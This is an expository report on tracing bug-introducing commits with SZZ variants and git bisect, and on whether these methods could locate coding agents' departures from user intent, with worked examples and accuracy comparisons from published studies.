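# Tracing where coding agents depart from user intent using version history

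## Version history, coding agents and user intent

A version control system stores each saved state of a program's code, along with who saved it and when. When a bug turns up, programmers can search this history for the change that caused it. Researchers have automated the search since 2005, when Śliwerski, Zimmermann and Zeller published the SZZ method, named after their initials.

AI coding agents, which write and edit software at a user's request, now make a large share of the changes in these histories. Like people, they introduce bugs. They also sometimes do something other than what the user wanted, in code that may still run without errors. A method for finding where a bug came from may not be able to find where an agent departed from the user's intent. Judging whether it can requires knowing what a version history contains and how an agent's work gets into it.

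### Commits, diffs and pull requests

Most programmers use Git, a free version control system that records a project's history as commits. Each commit is a saved snapshot of the whole project. According to the handbook on the Git website, if a file has not changed, Git stores only a link to the copy it already has. Each commit has an author, a date and a short message describing the change. Git also computes an identifier from the commit's content, so altering an old commit changes its identifier.

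Git shows what a commit changed by comparing its snapshot with the previous one. The result is a diff, a list of the lines that the commit removed and added. An edited line normally appears as one removal and one addition.

Not every edit ends up in a commit. A programmer edits files, selects the changes for the next snapshot (Git calls this staging) and then commits them. If someone writes a function at ten o'clock, rewrites it at eleven and commits at noon, the history holds only the eleven o'clock version.

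A branch is a separate line of commits where someone can work without changing the main version of the code. Merging brings the branch's changes into the main version. On hosting sites such as GitHub, this is usually done through a pull request, which is a proposal to merge the branch. A pull request shows the diff, a description and any discussion among reviewers, and it can contain many commits.

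Git has two commands for tracking down the origin of a problem. The first, git blame, shows the last commit that changed each line of a file. In an example on the Git website, fourteen neighbouring lines of a file from the Linux kernel trace back to three commits by three people, made in 2005, 2009 and 2014. This kind of line tracing is the core of SZZ and related algorithms.

The other command, git bisect, does not require a suspect line. The programmer names one commit where the software worked and a later one where it did not, and Git checks out the commit halfway between them for testing. Each test halves the range. In the handbook's example, there are about twelve commits to search, and three tests find the first bad one. Its message, "Secure this thing", gives a rough idea of what the author was trying to do, but does not show whether anyone had asked for the change, or in what words.

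### How an agent's work becomes a commit

A coding agent is a language model connected to tools that let it search files, edit them and run commands. Each use of a tool is a tool call. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*, the documentation for one widely used agent, divides the work into gathering context, taking action and verifying results, phases that blend together. OpenAI's *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* explains that the model in Codex keeps making tool calls until it produces a message for the user, which returns control to the user. A turn is the whole process from the user's request to that message.

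Anthropic's *Loop engineering* gives a simple example in which a user asks for a like button. The agent reads the code, makes the edit, runs the tests and hands the work back. The user then checks it and writes the next prompt. A session is a series of such turns, and the session log records the user's messages, the agent's replies and the tool calls.

A session may end without a commit, or with one that omits some of the agent's code. The best figures come from *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026), a collection of almost 18,000 sessions from developers who had installed a tool that logs their sessions and links them to commits. Only 59.4% of the agents' code ended up in users' commits. Users chose not to commit most of the rest. Agents overwrote a smaller part themselves, typically after pushback, meaning a message in which the user corrects the agent, rejects its work or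 reports a failure.

A user's request, the agent's misreading of it and the correction can all happen between two commits. The history then records the corrected version but not the mistake, so any method that works from commits will miss these cases.

Authorship also varies between sessions. Agents wrote more than 99% of the committed code in 41.1% of the sessions that Baumann and colleagues studied. In 25.0%, the user wrote all of it and the agent explained code or helped debug. In the remaining third or so, both contributed code. Linking a commit to an agent session is therefore not enough to determine whether the agent wrote a particular line.

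### What the user said and what the user meant

*Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020) lists several things an AI system might be aligned with. It starts with instructions, where the agent does what the user tells it to do, and expressed intentions, where it does what the user intends, then moves to preferences, interests and values. Gabriel illustrates the difference between instructions and intentions with King Midas, who asked that everything he touched turn to gold and got exactly that.

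*How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) kept only instructions and intentions from a similar list in *Position* (Shen, Knearem and colleagues, 2024). It kept only these two because chat logs do not contain the evidence needed to judge whether an agent served somebody's interests or values.

A departure from intent is an agent action that conflicts with what the user asked for or meant at the time. The following two examples come from the sessions that Tang and colleagues analysed.

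One developer asked for a minimal database change to let a single column hold empty values, but the agent expanded it into a full migration workflow. This departed from the developer's instruction, which explicitly limited the scope of the change.

Another developer, working on a web page that listed memes, asked "could we paginate?" The agent built infinite scroll, where more items load as the reader moves down the page, and described it as pagination. The developer replied by asking how to get to the next page. Nothing in the request ruled out infinite scroll, but the developer seems to have pictured page controls, so the agent departed from what the developer intended.

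Instructions and intentions require different evidence. Anyone with the session log can compare an instruction with the agent's work, but they have to infer an intention, usually from how the user reacts. Tang and colleagues therefore counted a misalignment, their word for such breakdowns, only where the user later objected in the conversation, so their data leave out users who fixed the code by hand without comment.

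The definition includes the words "at the time" because people change their minds. Baumann and colleagues classed the user as a "mind changer", someone who redirects the goal partway through, in 4.6% of the sessions where the agent wrote nearly everything and in 8.0% of the others. If a user asks for a blue button on Monday and a green one on Tuesday, Tuesday's commit undoes Monday's work even though the agent did what the user asked on Monday.

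### Scoring a method

Studies of tracing methods report their results as precision, recall and F1. Suppose a project has 1,000 commits, 20 of which introduced a bug, and a method flags 25 commits, 15 of them correctly.

Precision is the share of flagged items that are right, here 15/25 = 0.60. Recall is the share of right items that the method flagged, here 15/20 = 0.75. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two:

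F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2 × 0.60 × 0.75 / 1.35 ≈ 0.67

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it stays close to the lower of the two. A useless method that flagged all 1,000 commits would have perfect recall and a precision of 0.02. Its ordinary average would be 0.51, but its F1 would be about 0.04.

All of this assumes that somebody knows which 20 commits introduced the bugs. Reference labels (also called "ground truth", "oracle" or "gold standard") are the answers that a study treats as correct. Someone has to produce them, usually by reading and judging.

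Tang and colleagues used a language model to extract episodes of misalignment from 20,574 sessions. Two experts then read a random 200 of the episodes and judged 93% to be genuine, which gives an estimated precision of 0.93. Recall was harder to estimate because nobody had a list of the episodes the model missed. Instead, annotators read 30 sessions and rated the coverage of each from 0 to 2. The average rating of 1.77 is encouraging, but it is not a recall figure.

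Reference labels can also be unreliable. When two of the researchers independently labelled why each of 100 episodes had happened, they agreed 65% of the time and settled the rest by discussion to produce a gold standard. The language model matched that standard on 72% of the causes. It is hard to say how much of the remaining 28% was model error, given how often the researchers themselves disagreed. The same doubt applies to any score for a method that looks for departures from intent.

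### Two steps, and the reason to attempt them

Finding a departure from user intent through version history takes two steps. The first is to start from a commit that fixed a problem and trace back to the earlier commit that caused it. The second is to establish that the earlier commit shows the agent departing from what the user wanted.

The pagination case shows that the first step can succeed without revealing whether the agent departed from the user's intent. Suppose the developer had committed the infinite scroll and replaced it with page buttons a week later. Tracing the replaced lines would correctly lead to the infinite-scroll commit, but the diff would show working code, perhaps under a message such as "add pagination". The same diff and message would fit a user who had asked for infinite scroll and then changed their mind, so a reader would need the conversation to distinguish the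 two cases.

Researchers have studied tracing for two decades and have had agent sessions to study since 2025. No published study seems to have combined the two by checking traced commits against a record of what users had asked for, so any estimate of how well the whole procedure would work has to rely on evidence about its parts.

Tracing departures from user intent this way is attractive mainly because there is so much version history to study. GitHub logged 34.3 billion commits and 1.3 billion merged pull requests in the year to September 30, 2026, according to EconoTimes' *More Than 40% of September GitHub Pull Requests* (2026). Agents wrote the first drafts of 110 million pull requests in September, more than 40% of the month's total, up from 17% in March. Histories are also easy to get and search. Anyone who copies a public repository (a project's files and their history) gets all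 of its commits, and Git can search them without a network connection. If tracing could reliably identify even some departures, agent developers would have a very large stock of real failures to train and test on, without asking users.

Records of what users asked for are much scarcer. *AgentLogs* (Richards, Horikawa and colleagues, 2026) presents the largest public collection, with 363,624 tasks and their prompts. They come from GitHub's cloud agent platform, where anyone can view the logs of work on public repositories. Agents started about 300 times as many pull requests in September 2026 alone, although GitHub's totals generally include private repositories too. Only 2.18% of the popular repositories that the researchers checked had any agent tasks on the platform, and nearly all the sessions came from GitHub's Copilot.

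The collection also leaves out the commits themselves. They often appear in the logs, but Richards and colleagues warn that they may be hard to extract reliably. Baumann and colleagues link sessions to commits, but their sample is far smaller and comes from about 700 repositories whose owners opted in. Companies hold larger logs. Microsoft researchers have described 13.5 million conversations with coding agents, but they published only aggregate figures, without the prompts.

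Repositories contain some record of what users want. A few developers commit their chat histories along with their code, and Tang and colleagues found 14,789 such sessions in 1,441 repositories. More commonly, a project keeps a context file of standing instructions that agents are supposed to read before they start. *Do They Do as They Are Told?* (2026) compares 6,541 commits by agents, from 268 repositories, with the context files in those repositories. The same history can contain both a standing rule, such as always adding a test, and the work that should have followed it. A context file does not contain the specific request that led to a commit, and the pagination case depended on such a request.

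## How line tracing finds the commit that introduced a bug

Line tracing assumes that the lines a fix removes or rewrites are the faulty ones, so the commit that last changed them probably introduced the bug. SZZ automates this tracing and can cover a project's whole history without running any of its code.

### The SZZ procedure

*When Do Changes Induce Fixes?* (Śliwerski, Zimmermann and Zeller, 2005) introduced the method for CVS, a version control system that many projects used before Git, and Bugzilla, a database of bug reports. Git has equivalents of the CVS commands the method used, so the steps have stayed much the same.

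The procedure begins by finding the commit that fixed a reported bug. Programmers often put the report's number in the commit message, as in "Fixed bug 42233", but some messages contain other numbers, as in "Updated copyrights to 2004". SZZ therefore gives each possible link between a commit and a bug report two scores. The syntactic score, from 0 to 2, depends on the message. A link gets one point if the number is written as a bug number, as in "bug 42233", and another if the message contains a keyword such as "fixed" or consists only of numbers.

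The semantic score runs from 0 to 4 and depends on the bug report. A link gets one point for each of these conditions:

- The bug's status has been "fixed" at least once.
- The report's short description appears in the commit message.
- The commit's author is the person assigned to the bug.
- The report has one of the changed files as an attachment.

SZZ accepts a link if its semantic score is at least 2, or if its semantic score is 1 and its syntactic score is at least 1.

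At this stage, Śliwerski and colleagues matched only 47% of the fixed bugs in Eclipse, a programming tool, and 55% of those in Mozilla, the browser project, before discarding the weakest links. SZZ cannot trace the other bugs because it has no matched fix to start from. One Eclipse link scored zero on the semantic scale because the programmer had typed 53784 instead of 53284.

Linking commits to bug reports is easier when a project has a firm convention for it. *SZZ Unleashed* (Borg, Svensson and colleagues, 2019) presents a version of SZZ for Git and tries it on Jenkins, an automation server. Jenkins developers put identifiers such as "JENKINS-" plus a number in their commit messages. If several commits mention the same report, the program skips merges and takes the most recent remaining commit. For projects with less orderly records, researchers often treat any commit whose message contains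 "fix" as a bug fix.

Once SZZ has a bug-fixing commit, it compares that commit with the version before it and lists the lines that the fix deleted or changed. It then runs line tracing on those lines in the earlier version, where they still exist in their faulty form. Each commit that the tracing returns is a candidate for the one that introduced the bug.

Finally, SZZ rules out commits made after the bug was reported, since they cannot have caused the reported failure. In an example from the 2005 paper, a fix changes three lines that were last edited in February, May and June 2003. The bug was reported in April, so only the February commit remains.

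The date rule has two exceptions. SZZ keeps a late candidate that is a fix, because it may have been a partial repair that a later commit finished. It also keeps a late candidate if tracing from a different bug leads to the same commit and the dates fit. The first exception is sensible because fixes often go wrong. By SZZ's count, 23.7% of the bug-fixing changes in Eclipse led to a later fix, compared with 8.1% of other changes. In Mozilla the figures were 45.2% and 38.1%.

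When a programmer fixes a bug that nobody reported, there is no report date to compare with, and SZZ keeps every candidate.

### An export function in four commits

The following invented example shows what the procedure returns.

- **C1.** In March, a programmer writes a function that exports a shop's orders to a file.
- **C2.** In May, the programmer asks a coding agent to make the export faster. The agent adds two lines that skip archived orders.
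- **C3.** A week later, an automatic formatter changes the indentation from two spaces to four.
- **C4.** In June, somebody reports that old orders are missing from the export, and the programmer deletes the two lines.

After C2, the function looks like this:

```
def export_orders(db, out):
  for row in db.orders():
    if row.archived:
      continue
    out.write(to_csv(row))
```

The export is indeed faster, because it writes fewer orders. C3 changes the spacing of every line except the first. Just before C4, git blame gives these results:

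| Line | Plain git blame | Ignoring whitespace |
|---|---|---|
| `def export_orders(db, out):` | C1 | C1 |
| `for row in db.orders():` | C3 | C1 |
| `if row.archived:` | C3 | C2 |
| `continue` | C3 | C2 |
| `out.write(to_csv(row))` | C3 | C1 |

SZZ traces only the two lines that C4 deleted. Plain tracing leads from both lines to C3, so SZZ attributes the missing orders to the formatter. The date check does not rule out C3, because the bug report came after it. If the report had arrived between C2 and C3, SZZ would have rejected C3 and returned nothing, because the original method does not search further back after rejecting a candidate.

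Git's manual describes a `-w` option that ignores whitespace when comparing versions. With this option, both deleted lines lead to C2, the correct commit.

The option ignores only whitespace changes, but formatters often change more than whitespace. Some move an opening bracket onto its own line, which changes the text of the line it came from. For these cases, Git has `--ignore-rev`, which treats a named commit as if it had never happened. This option would also skip C3, but someone has to know that C3 was a formatting commit and name it.

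### Fixes that leave nothing to trace

The example works because C4 deletes something. Suppose instead that the original function had one line for exporting current orders and another for archived orders, and that the agent sped it up by deleting the second line. The fix would only add that line back, so SZZ would have no deleted line to trace.

*Evaluating SZZ Implementations* (Lyu, Kang and colleagues, 2023) uses a term from earlier research, "ghost commits", for commits that SZZ cannot handle. The study found that more than 17% of bug fixes in the Linux kernel remove no lines. One of these fixes only adds a two-line check to a function.

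Some methods try to trace fixes that add lines by tracing the code around those lines. *A comprehensive evaluation of SZZ Variants through a developer-informed oracle* (Rosa, Pascarella and colleagues, 2023) reviews several variants, including A-SZZ, which traces the whole block containing the added lines as if the fix had changed all of it. The paper also proposes a narrower method that traces other lines that define or use the variables in the added lines.

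Neither would help if C2 had only deleted a line, because git blame never lists a commit that adds no lines. Tracing the surrounding block would lead to C1, so the programmer would get the blame for the agent's deletion.

Git's manual warns that git blame reports nothing about deleted or replaced lines. It points to a different command that searches the history for a piece of text and shows when it appeared or disappeared. Searching for the restored line, which SZZ does not do, would find C2 if the programmer restored it with the same wording.

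The dependence approach compares how code behaves rather than its text. It builds a graph of which statements control whether others run and which supply values to others. Davies, Roper and Wood (2014), in *Comparing text-based and dependence-based approaches for determining the origins of bugs*, illustrate it with an Eclipse bug in which a loop crashed when a variable was empty. The fix wrapped the loop in a check. Line tracing finds nothing, but the graph shows that the loop used to run whenever the function did and now depends on the check. The method looks for the version that created the old dependence, which here is the one that first added the function.

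The dependence approach also misses the origins of some bugs. Another Eclipse fix stopped colour values from going below zero by wrapping three numbers in a call to a maximum function. This didn't change any dependences, so the method finds nothing, while line tracing finds the right version. The inventors of the dependence approach also reported that it took about 7.2 times as long as line tracing on average.

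### What the variants change

Most SZZ variants keep the tracing step. Some also discard changes that could not have caused a bug, while others choose among the candidate commits or follow a line further back.

AG-SZZ deals with cosmetic edits. *Automatic Identification of Bug-Introducing Changes* (Kim, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2006) introduces it with an example. A programmer types `==` instead of `!=`, so a function that should print a report if one exists does the opposite. A second programmer renames the function and moves a bracket. A third corrects the operator, and in the same commit edits a comment and deletes a blank line. The original SZZ traces the comment and the blank line as possible sources of the bug. When it traces the faulty line, it stops at the second programmer's commit, which moved the bracket, instead of reaching the first programmer's, which introduced the bug.

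AG-SZZ ignores comments, blank lines and formatting, so it traces the line back to the first programmer. It also builds an annotation graph, which connects each line to its counterpart in the previous version, so it can follow a line back into a function that has since been renamed. Kim and colleagues also suggest optionally leaving out any fix that changes more than five times the median number of files. The large commits they inspected were mostly renamings.

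Rosa and colleagues describe several methods that build on AG-SZZ. DJ-SZZ uses a comparison tool built for Java, so it can leave out lines that do nothing when the program runs, such as import statements. MA-SZZ removes candidate commits that do not themselves change the source code. These include commits that copy or merge a branch and commits that only change a file's properties, such as who may open it.

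RA-SZZ adds a filter for refactoring, which is reorganising code without changing what it does. If a commit between C2 and C4 had renamed `row` to `order`, every line containing the name would have changed, and line tracing would wrongly blame that commit even if it ignored whitespace. RA-SZZ uses a separate tool to detect and skip such edits. Lyu and colleagues noted in 2023 that these approaches existed only for Java, so they could not apply them to the Linux kernel, which is written in C.

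When code moves between files, `git blame` normally stops at the commit that put the code in its new file. The `-C` option partly solves this by looking for the original in other files.

Even with this filtering, tracing a fix often leads to more than one commit. Suppose C4 also corrected a misplaced comma in the `out.write` line. The two deleted lines lead to C2 and the changed line leads to C1, so AG-SZZ returns both commits.

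L-SZZ and R-SZZ each return a single commit. L-SZZ picks the candidate that changed the most code, here C1, which created the whole function. R-SZZ picks the latest, C2. Choosing the latest makes some sense because a bug that needs several pieces of code cannot appear until someone adds the last one. But Davies and colleagues, who introduced both rules, found some bugs that came from the earliest change involved and others that came from the most recent.

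Before tracing, Neural-SZZ uses a trained model to rank the deleted lines by how likely each is to have caused the bug, then traces the top-ranked lines. In the export example, a good ranking would put the two lines that skip archived orders above the line with the comma, and tracing those two lines would lead only to C2.

V-SZZ, which was designed for security vulnerabilities, follows each line to its earliest ancestor instead of stopping at the last change. This makes no difference for the two lines in the export example, because they first appeared in C2, but it would matter if the agent had edited an existing line. Suppose C2 had changed `db.orders()` to `db.active_orders()`, and C4 had changed it back. The earliest ancestor of that line is in C1, so V-SZZ would attribute the agent's error to the programmer. A study that used V-SZZ to count agents' mistakes would miss many that consisted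 of small edits to human code.

Lyu and colleagues propose another method, TC-SZZ, which repeats git blame until it reaches the first version of a line and treats every commit along the way as a candidate. For the edited line it would return C3, C2 and C1, only one of which introduced the bug. The program by Borg and colleagues lets users set how far back to go, with a default of three steps.

These rules all depend on the text of the changes, the dates and, for Neural-SZZ, patterns from past bugs, not on what the code is supposed to do. They also start from the place where somebody repaired the code, and as Davies and colleagues point out, the bug may not have begun there.

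### Searching by test with git bisect

Git bisect tests old versions of the program instead of examining the text of the changes. For the export function, a test could create a database with one archived order, run the export and check whether the order appears in the file. C1 passes, but C2 and C3 fail, so the search ends at C2. The formatting in C3 and the form of the fix don't affect the result. The search would find C2 even if the agent had only deleted a line, and it can run before anyone has written a fix.

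Each test halves the range, so searching n commits takes about log₂ n tests, and doubling the length of the history adds only one test. *Fighting regressions with git bisect* (Couder, 2009) shows a search between two releases of the Linux kernel. With 10,928 commits left to check, Git estimates about 14 more steps, which is close to log₂ 10,928, or about 13.4.

Each step can still be slow, because Git has to restore an old version and the user may have to build it before testing. A script can do the building and testing unattended. It reports 0 if the version works and a number from 1 to 127 if it does not, except for 125, which means the version cannot be tested. Git's manual advises keeping the script outside the repository, so that restoring old versions does not interfere with it.

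The test has to give the same answer every time. If an export fails only sometimes, a single passing run can send the search into the wrong half of the history, and the later steps will not correct it. The search also relies on the behaviour having changed only once. If somebody broke the export, repaired it and broke it again, two commits introduced the bug, and bisect will report only one.

Old versions must also build. If one doesn't, bisect can skip it and test a neighbour, but the commit that introduced the bug may be among those skipped. In one of Couder's examples, the search ends with a list of four commits, any of which could be the first bad one. This can happen on a branch where someone committed half-finished work. Git's manual describes a setting that ignores the individual commits on a merged branch and tests only the result of the merge. This avoids the broken versions, but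 the search can then identify only the merge, which may contain many changes.

Bisect is hard to use on thousands of projects at once because it needs a working build and a suitable test for every bug. SZZ needs only the version history and a way to recognise fixes.

The two methods can also give different answers when both work correctly. Suppose the export function in C1 prints each customer's name and assumes that every order has a customer. A later commit lets people order as guests, and the export starts to crash. The programmer fixes the line that prints the name. Line tracing leads from that line to C1, where the assumption entered the code, while bisect leads to the commit that allowed guest orders, because that is when the export first failed. Śliwerski and colleagues drew this distinction in their original paper, contrasting changes that a fix later undoes with changes that make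 an automated test fail.

According to Git's manual, bisect can find the commit that changed any property of a project, not just one that introduced a bug, so in principle a test could describe what a user asked for. This suits the export case, where the agent broke something that used to work, better than the earlier pagination case, where the agent built infinite scroll and the developer seems to have wanted page controls. The site had never had page controls, so a test for them would fail on every version, and bisect would have no working version to start from. Someone could instead search for the commit where infinite scroll first appeared, but they would first have to learn from the developer that it was the mistake.

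## How often line tracing is wrong, and why

In recent tests, more than half of the commits that the original SZZ returns are wrong, and it misses roughly a third of the commits it should find. Later rule-based variants are not clearly better. The figures depend on who supplied the right answers and how the researchers calculated precision.

### Where the reference labels come from

Rosa, Pascarella and colleagues (2021) point out in *Evaluating SZZ Implementations Through a Developer-informed Oracle* that the original SZZ was published without being tested against reference labels, and that the inventors of most variants judged the results themselves, though they had not developed the projects involved.

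Rosa and colleagues looked instead for fix messages in which a developer names the commit responsible, such as "fix bug in comparator introduced by e58f75d". They started with 19.6 million commits from GitHub. Automatic filters that analysed the grammar of each message reduced these to 3,585. Two people then checked each one, and a commit stayed only if both accepted it. That left 1,930 fixes from 1,625 projects.

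People who knew the code supplied these labels, but only about one commit in 10,000 made it into the set. Rosa and colleagues acknowledge that fixes with a documented cause may differ from other fixes. One likely difference is that the developer had to find the earlier commit first, and `git blame` is an obvious way to do that, so the set may favour bugs whose cause line tracing can find. The filters also dropped messages about reverting the named commit, which is a natural response to an agent's unwanted change.

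Linux kernel developers label their own fixes in a more standard way. Since October 2013, their commit messages have included a line that starts with "Fixes:" and gives the identifier of the commit that introduced the bug. Lyu and colleagues collected 76,046 fixes with these tags, up to November 2022. Reviewers see the tag along with the code, and the set covers one project in depth rather than one or two fixes from each of many. But under the kernel's guidelines, developers should add the tag only "if possible", so the set favors bugs whose origin somebody could identify. About 96% of the fixes are tagged with a single commit, and Lyu and colleagues cannot tell whether that reflects how bugs arise or just the kernel's conventions. They checked 383 tags by hand and judged that about four in five clearly pointed to the cause.

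The third main source is manual labelling. In *Exploring and Exploiting the Correlations between Bug-Inducing and Bug-Fixing Commits*, Wen, Wu and colleagues (2019) searched bug reports from six Apache projects for phrases such as "caused by" and "introduced by". Two doctoral students read the matches and dropped any case that either was unsure about. This produced 263 bugs. The researchers added 70 from GNU programs, where an earlier team had found the bug-introducing commits by testing. The researchers discarded fixes that served more than one purpose. Their set therefore favours well-documented bugs with tidy fixes, in large projects that keep orderly records.

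All three sets leave out bugs that no commit in the repository introduced, such as those caused by a change in an outside library. SZZ still returns a commit for many of these fixes, always a wrong one, and the published scores don't count those errors. The scores also assume that somebody has already confirmed each fix. Lyu and colleagues cite earlier research in which SZZ had to find the fixes itself. About half of the commits it identified as bug fixes were something else, because people had filed other requests as bugs, and it missed about a fifth of the real fixes.

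### Checking results without labels

*A Framework for Evaluating the Results of the SZZ Approach* (da Costa, McIntosh and colleagues, 2017) tested without labels whether SZZ's results were plausible. It applied three checks to the results for about 32,000 bug-fixing changes from ten Apache projects.

The first check uses the earliest release that the developers listed as having the bug. If every commit that SZZ flags came after that release, SZZ must be wrong. The original method failed this check for at most 9% of the bugs in any project. R-SZZ, which returns only the latest candidate, failed for roughly 30% to 50%. Methods that return many commits pass more easily, since one early candidate is enough.

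The second check counts how many later bugs SZZ traces to the same commit. In the ActiveMQ project, SZZ traced 74 bugs to a single commit that had imported the existing code from an older version control system. The bugs were probably introduced by earlier commits in the old system's history, which SZZ could not search.

The third check measures the time between the first and last commits flagged for the same bug. With the original SZZ, the gap was at least a year for 65% of bugs with more than one flagged commit. With MA-SZZ, which ignores merges and similar commits, the share was 46%. Some bugs do build up over years, but it is hard to believe that about half do.

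Da Costa and colleagues then examined 60 of MA-SZZ's most extreme results by hand and found problems with 38 of them, compared with one of 60 results from the other end of the scale. Anyone could run the same checks on a history of agent-written code before paying people to label it.

### Accuracy, and two ways to calculate precision

*LLM-Based Agents for Identifying Bug-Introducing Commits* (Risse and Böhme, 2026) compares rule-based methods with a newer method that uses a language model and scores well above them. On a sample of 200 Linux fixes, the original SZZ had a precision of 0.49, a recall of 0.60 and an F1 of 0.54. The six rule-based variants had lower F1 scores, from 0.44 to 0.52. The original also had the highest F1 of the rule-based methods on the Apache bugs, at 0.48. R-SZZ did better on 100 fixes to C and C++ projects from Rosa's data, with an F1 of 0.59 compared with 0.53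 for the original.

The results for the Java fixes in Rosa's data are more confusing, because two studies from 2026 report very different precision for the same methods. *Rethinking SZZ Search Strategies* (Kondo, Kondo and colleagues, 2026) is the second of these studies.

| Method | Precision, Risse and Böhme | Precision, Kondo and colleagues | Recall, Risse and Böhme | Recall, Kondo and colleagues |
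|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original SZZ | 0.48 | 0.28 | 0.68 | 0.66 |
| AG-SZZ | 0.45 | 0.26 | 0.59 | 0.60 |
| MA-SZZ | 0.43 | 0.24 | 0.56 | 0.57 |
| RA-SZZ | 0.37 | 0.25 | 0.48 | 0.49 |
| L-SZZ | 0.41 | 0.48 | 0.41 | 0.42 |
| R-SZZ | 0.47 | 0.54 | 0.47 | 0.47 |

The first study sampled 75 fixes and the second sampled 79. Both teams ran implementations that Rosa and colleagues had published, though possibly different versions. Neither difference seems to matter much, since the recall figures are almost identical. The gap in precision comes mainly from how the two studies calculated it.

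Risse and Böhme calculate precision separately for each fix and then take the average. Kondo and colleagues pool all the flagged commits and calculate precision once:

averaged precision = sum over fixes of (right commits / flagged commits) / number of fixes

pooled precision = all right commits / all flagged commits

Suppose a method flags one commit for the first fix and nine for the second, and one commit is right in each case. Its average precision per fix is (1 + 1/9) / 2 ≈ 0.56, but its pooled precision is 2/10 = 0.20. Pooling gives more weight to fixes with many flagged commits, where most of the commits are wrong. In Kondo and colleagues' test, the original SZZ flagged 186 commits for the 79 fixes, and 52 were right, so its pooled precision was 52/186 ≈ 0.28.

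A few fixes can dominate a pooled score. Rosa and colleagues ran Borg and colleagues' SZZ Unleashed on 1,115 fixes and measured a precision of 0.09. Three of the fixes accounted for 72 flagged commits, and only three of those commits were correct. Leaving out every fix with more than 20 flagged commits doubled the precision to 0.18.

R-SZZ and L-SZZ, by contrast, have higher precision when pooled than when averaged over fixes. They return at most one commit per fix, and sometimes none. In Kondo and colleagues' test, R-SZZ returned 69 commits, of which 37 were right, so its pooled precision was 37/69 ≈ 0.54. If a fix with no answer counts as zero, the average over all 79 fixes is 37/79 ≈ 0.47, which matches Risse and Böhme's figure. Risse and Böhme don't say how they treat unanswered fixes, but they apparently counted them as zero.

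The choice between averaging and pooling changes which rule-based method scores best. On the Java fixes, the original SZZ has the highest F1 of the six with averaging (0.57), while R-SZZ has the highest with pooling (0.50, against 0.39 for the original). Averaged precision suits a programmer who wants to know how far to trust the answer for one bug. The pooled figure is the relevant one for a researcher who collects flagged commits in bulk, such as possible mistakes by agents, because each commit is a separate item.

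Lyu and colleagues report a precision of 0.42 for the original SZZ on the full Linux set, lower than the 0.49 in Risse and Böhme's sample. This gap probably has the same explanation. Lyu and colleagues' formula describes an average, but their recall and the number of commits flagged per fix imply a pooled precision of about 0.42.

Discarding commits made after the bug report helps only a little. On the 129 fixes in Rosa and colleagues' test that had a bug report, it raised the original method's precision from 0.38 to 0.39 and R-SZZ's from 0.64 to 0.67. Only 11% of the fixes in their full set mention a report.

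### Fixes that lead nowhere, or to the wrong commit

Switching to another variant rarely rescues a failed trace. Rosa and colleagues found 311 fixes on which every variant they tested failed. Lyu and colleagues sorted all 76,046 Linux fixes by what happened when the original SZZ traced them:

| Result | Share of fixes |
|---|---|
| Found every bug-introducing commit | 57.7% |
| Found some of them | 1.3% |
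| Failed: the fix removes no lines | 17.5% |
| Failed: the bug-introducing commit adds no lines | 0.5% |
| Failed: the bug began in another file | 7.2% |
| Failed: the bug began elsewhere in the same function | 6.6% |
| Failed: the bug began elsewhere in the same file | 5.2% |
| Failed: an older edit to the same line caused the bug | 4.1% |

Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AgenticSZZ*, made a similar count for 2,102 fixes from Linux, Apache and other GitHub projects. Line tracing led directly to 57.2% of the 2,272 commits that introduced the bugs. Another 28.0% were either older (10.3%) or newer (17.7%) than the commit that tracing returned. For 14.1% there were no removed lines to trace, and the remaining 0.7% were on parallel branches.

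Fixes that only add lines are the largest cause of failure on Linux. Excluding them raises the original method's recall there from 0.58 to 0.70. In Shi and colleagues' data, they account for 17.2% of the bug-introducing commits in Linux but only 4.2% in the Apache projects. When Shi and colleagues traced the two lines before and after each added block, they found the right commit in 54% of these cases.

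Bugs that begin in another file are harder to trace. Lyu and colleagues give an example in which one commit changed a constant that several files used, so each of those files needed a unit conversion. The commit missed one file, and a later fix added the conversion there. Nothing in the history of the repaired file leads to the commit that changed the constant.

More than 13% of the bug-introducing commits in Linux share no file with the fix. The 7.2% in the table is lower, probably because Lyu and colleagues had already counted many of these cases as fixes that remove no lines.

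Similar problems arise within a single file. Suppose a programmer renames a function but forgets to update a line that calls it. The fix changes that line, so tracing leads to the commit that added the call, which was correct at the time. The renaming came later, so tracing the line further back can't find it. Shi and colleagues counted 402 cases where the right commit was newer than the one tracing returned, and 235 where it was older. Among the Apache projects, newer commits made up almost a third of the total.

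Going further back does help find the cause of some bugs. Lyu and colleagues found 3,115 Linux fixes where an older edit to the same line had caused the bug. In 1,272 of them, running `git blame` a second time would have found that edit. In another 1,489, the line had been wrong since it was first written. Shi and colleagues report a larger share of older commits because their share isn't limited to edits of the same line.

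When a first attempt at a fix fails and a second one succeeds, SZZ also returns the failed attempt, while the developer's label may name the commit that introduced the bug. Reverts cause a similar problem because Git attributes the restored lines to whoever restored them, even if the bug was in those lines all along. Da Costa and colleagues and Rosa and colleagues both found cases of this.

### Tangled fixes and refactoring

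A tangled commit mixes changes that have different purposes, and each unrelated edit can add a wrong candidate.

*A Fine-grained Data Set and Analysis of Tangling in Bug Fixing Commits* (2020) measures how common such edits are. It labels by purpose the 289,904 lines changed in 3,498 commits that fixed 2,328 bugs in 28 Java projects. Most of the changes updated other material, such as tests and documentation, rather than repairing the bugs.

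Files that contain only tests or documentation are easy to skip automatically, but unrelated edits to source code are harder to filter out. Rosa and colleagues describe a fix that added two lines and deleted two. The added lines restored a missing `else` branch, which was the whole repair. SZZ traced the deleted lines, which were unrelated to the repair.

Even a fix with a single purpose can produce many candidates. Wen and colleagues discarded the tangled fixes they found in the Apache projects, but in Risse and Böhme's comparison, the original SZZ still had its lowest precision, 0.41, on the remaining bugs. The size of the fixes may be one reason. Shi and colleagues report that 30% of the Apache bugs that line tracing can find have fixes that delete at least ten lines and trace back to three or more commits.

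Refactoring also misleads line tracing. Risse and Böhme cite earlier research that attributes 6.5% of wrongly flagged changes to it. RA-SZZ builds on MA-SZZ and tries to filter out refactoring changes. In Kondo and colleagues' test, it flagged 22 fewer wrong commits than MA-SZZ, but also 6 fewer right ones. Pooled precision barely changed, and recall fell from 0.57 to 0.49.

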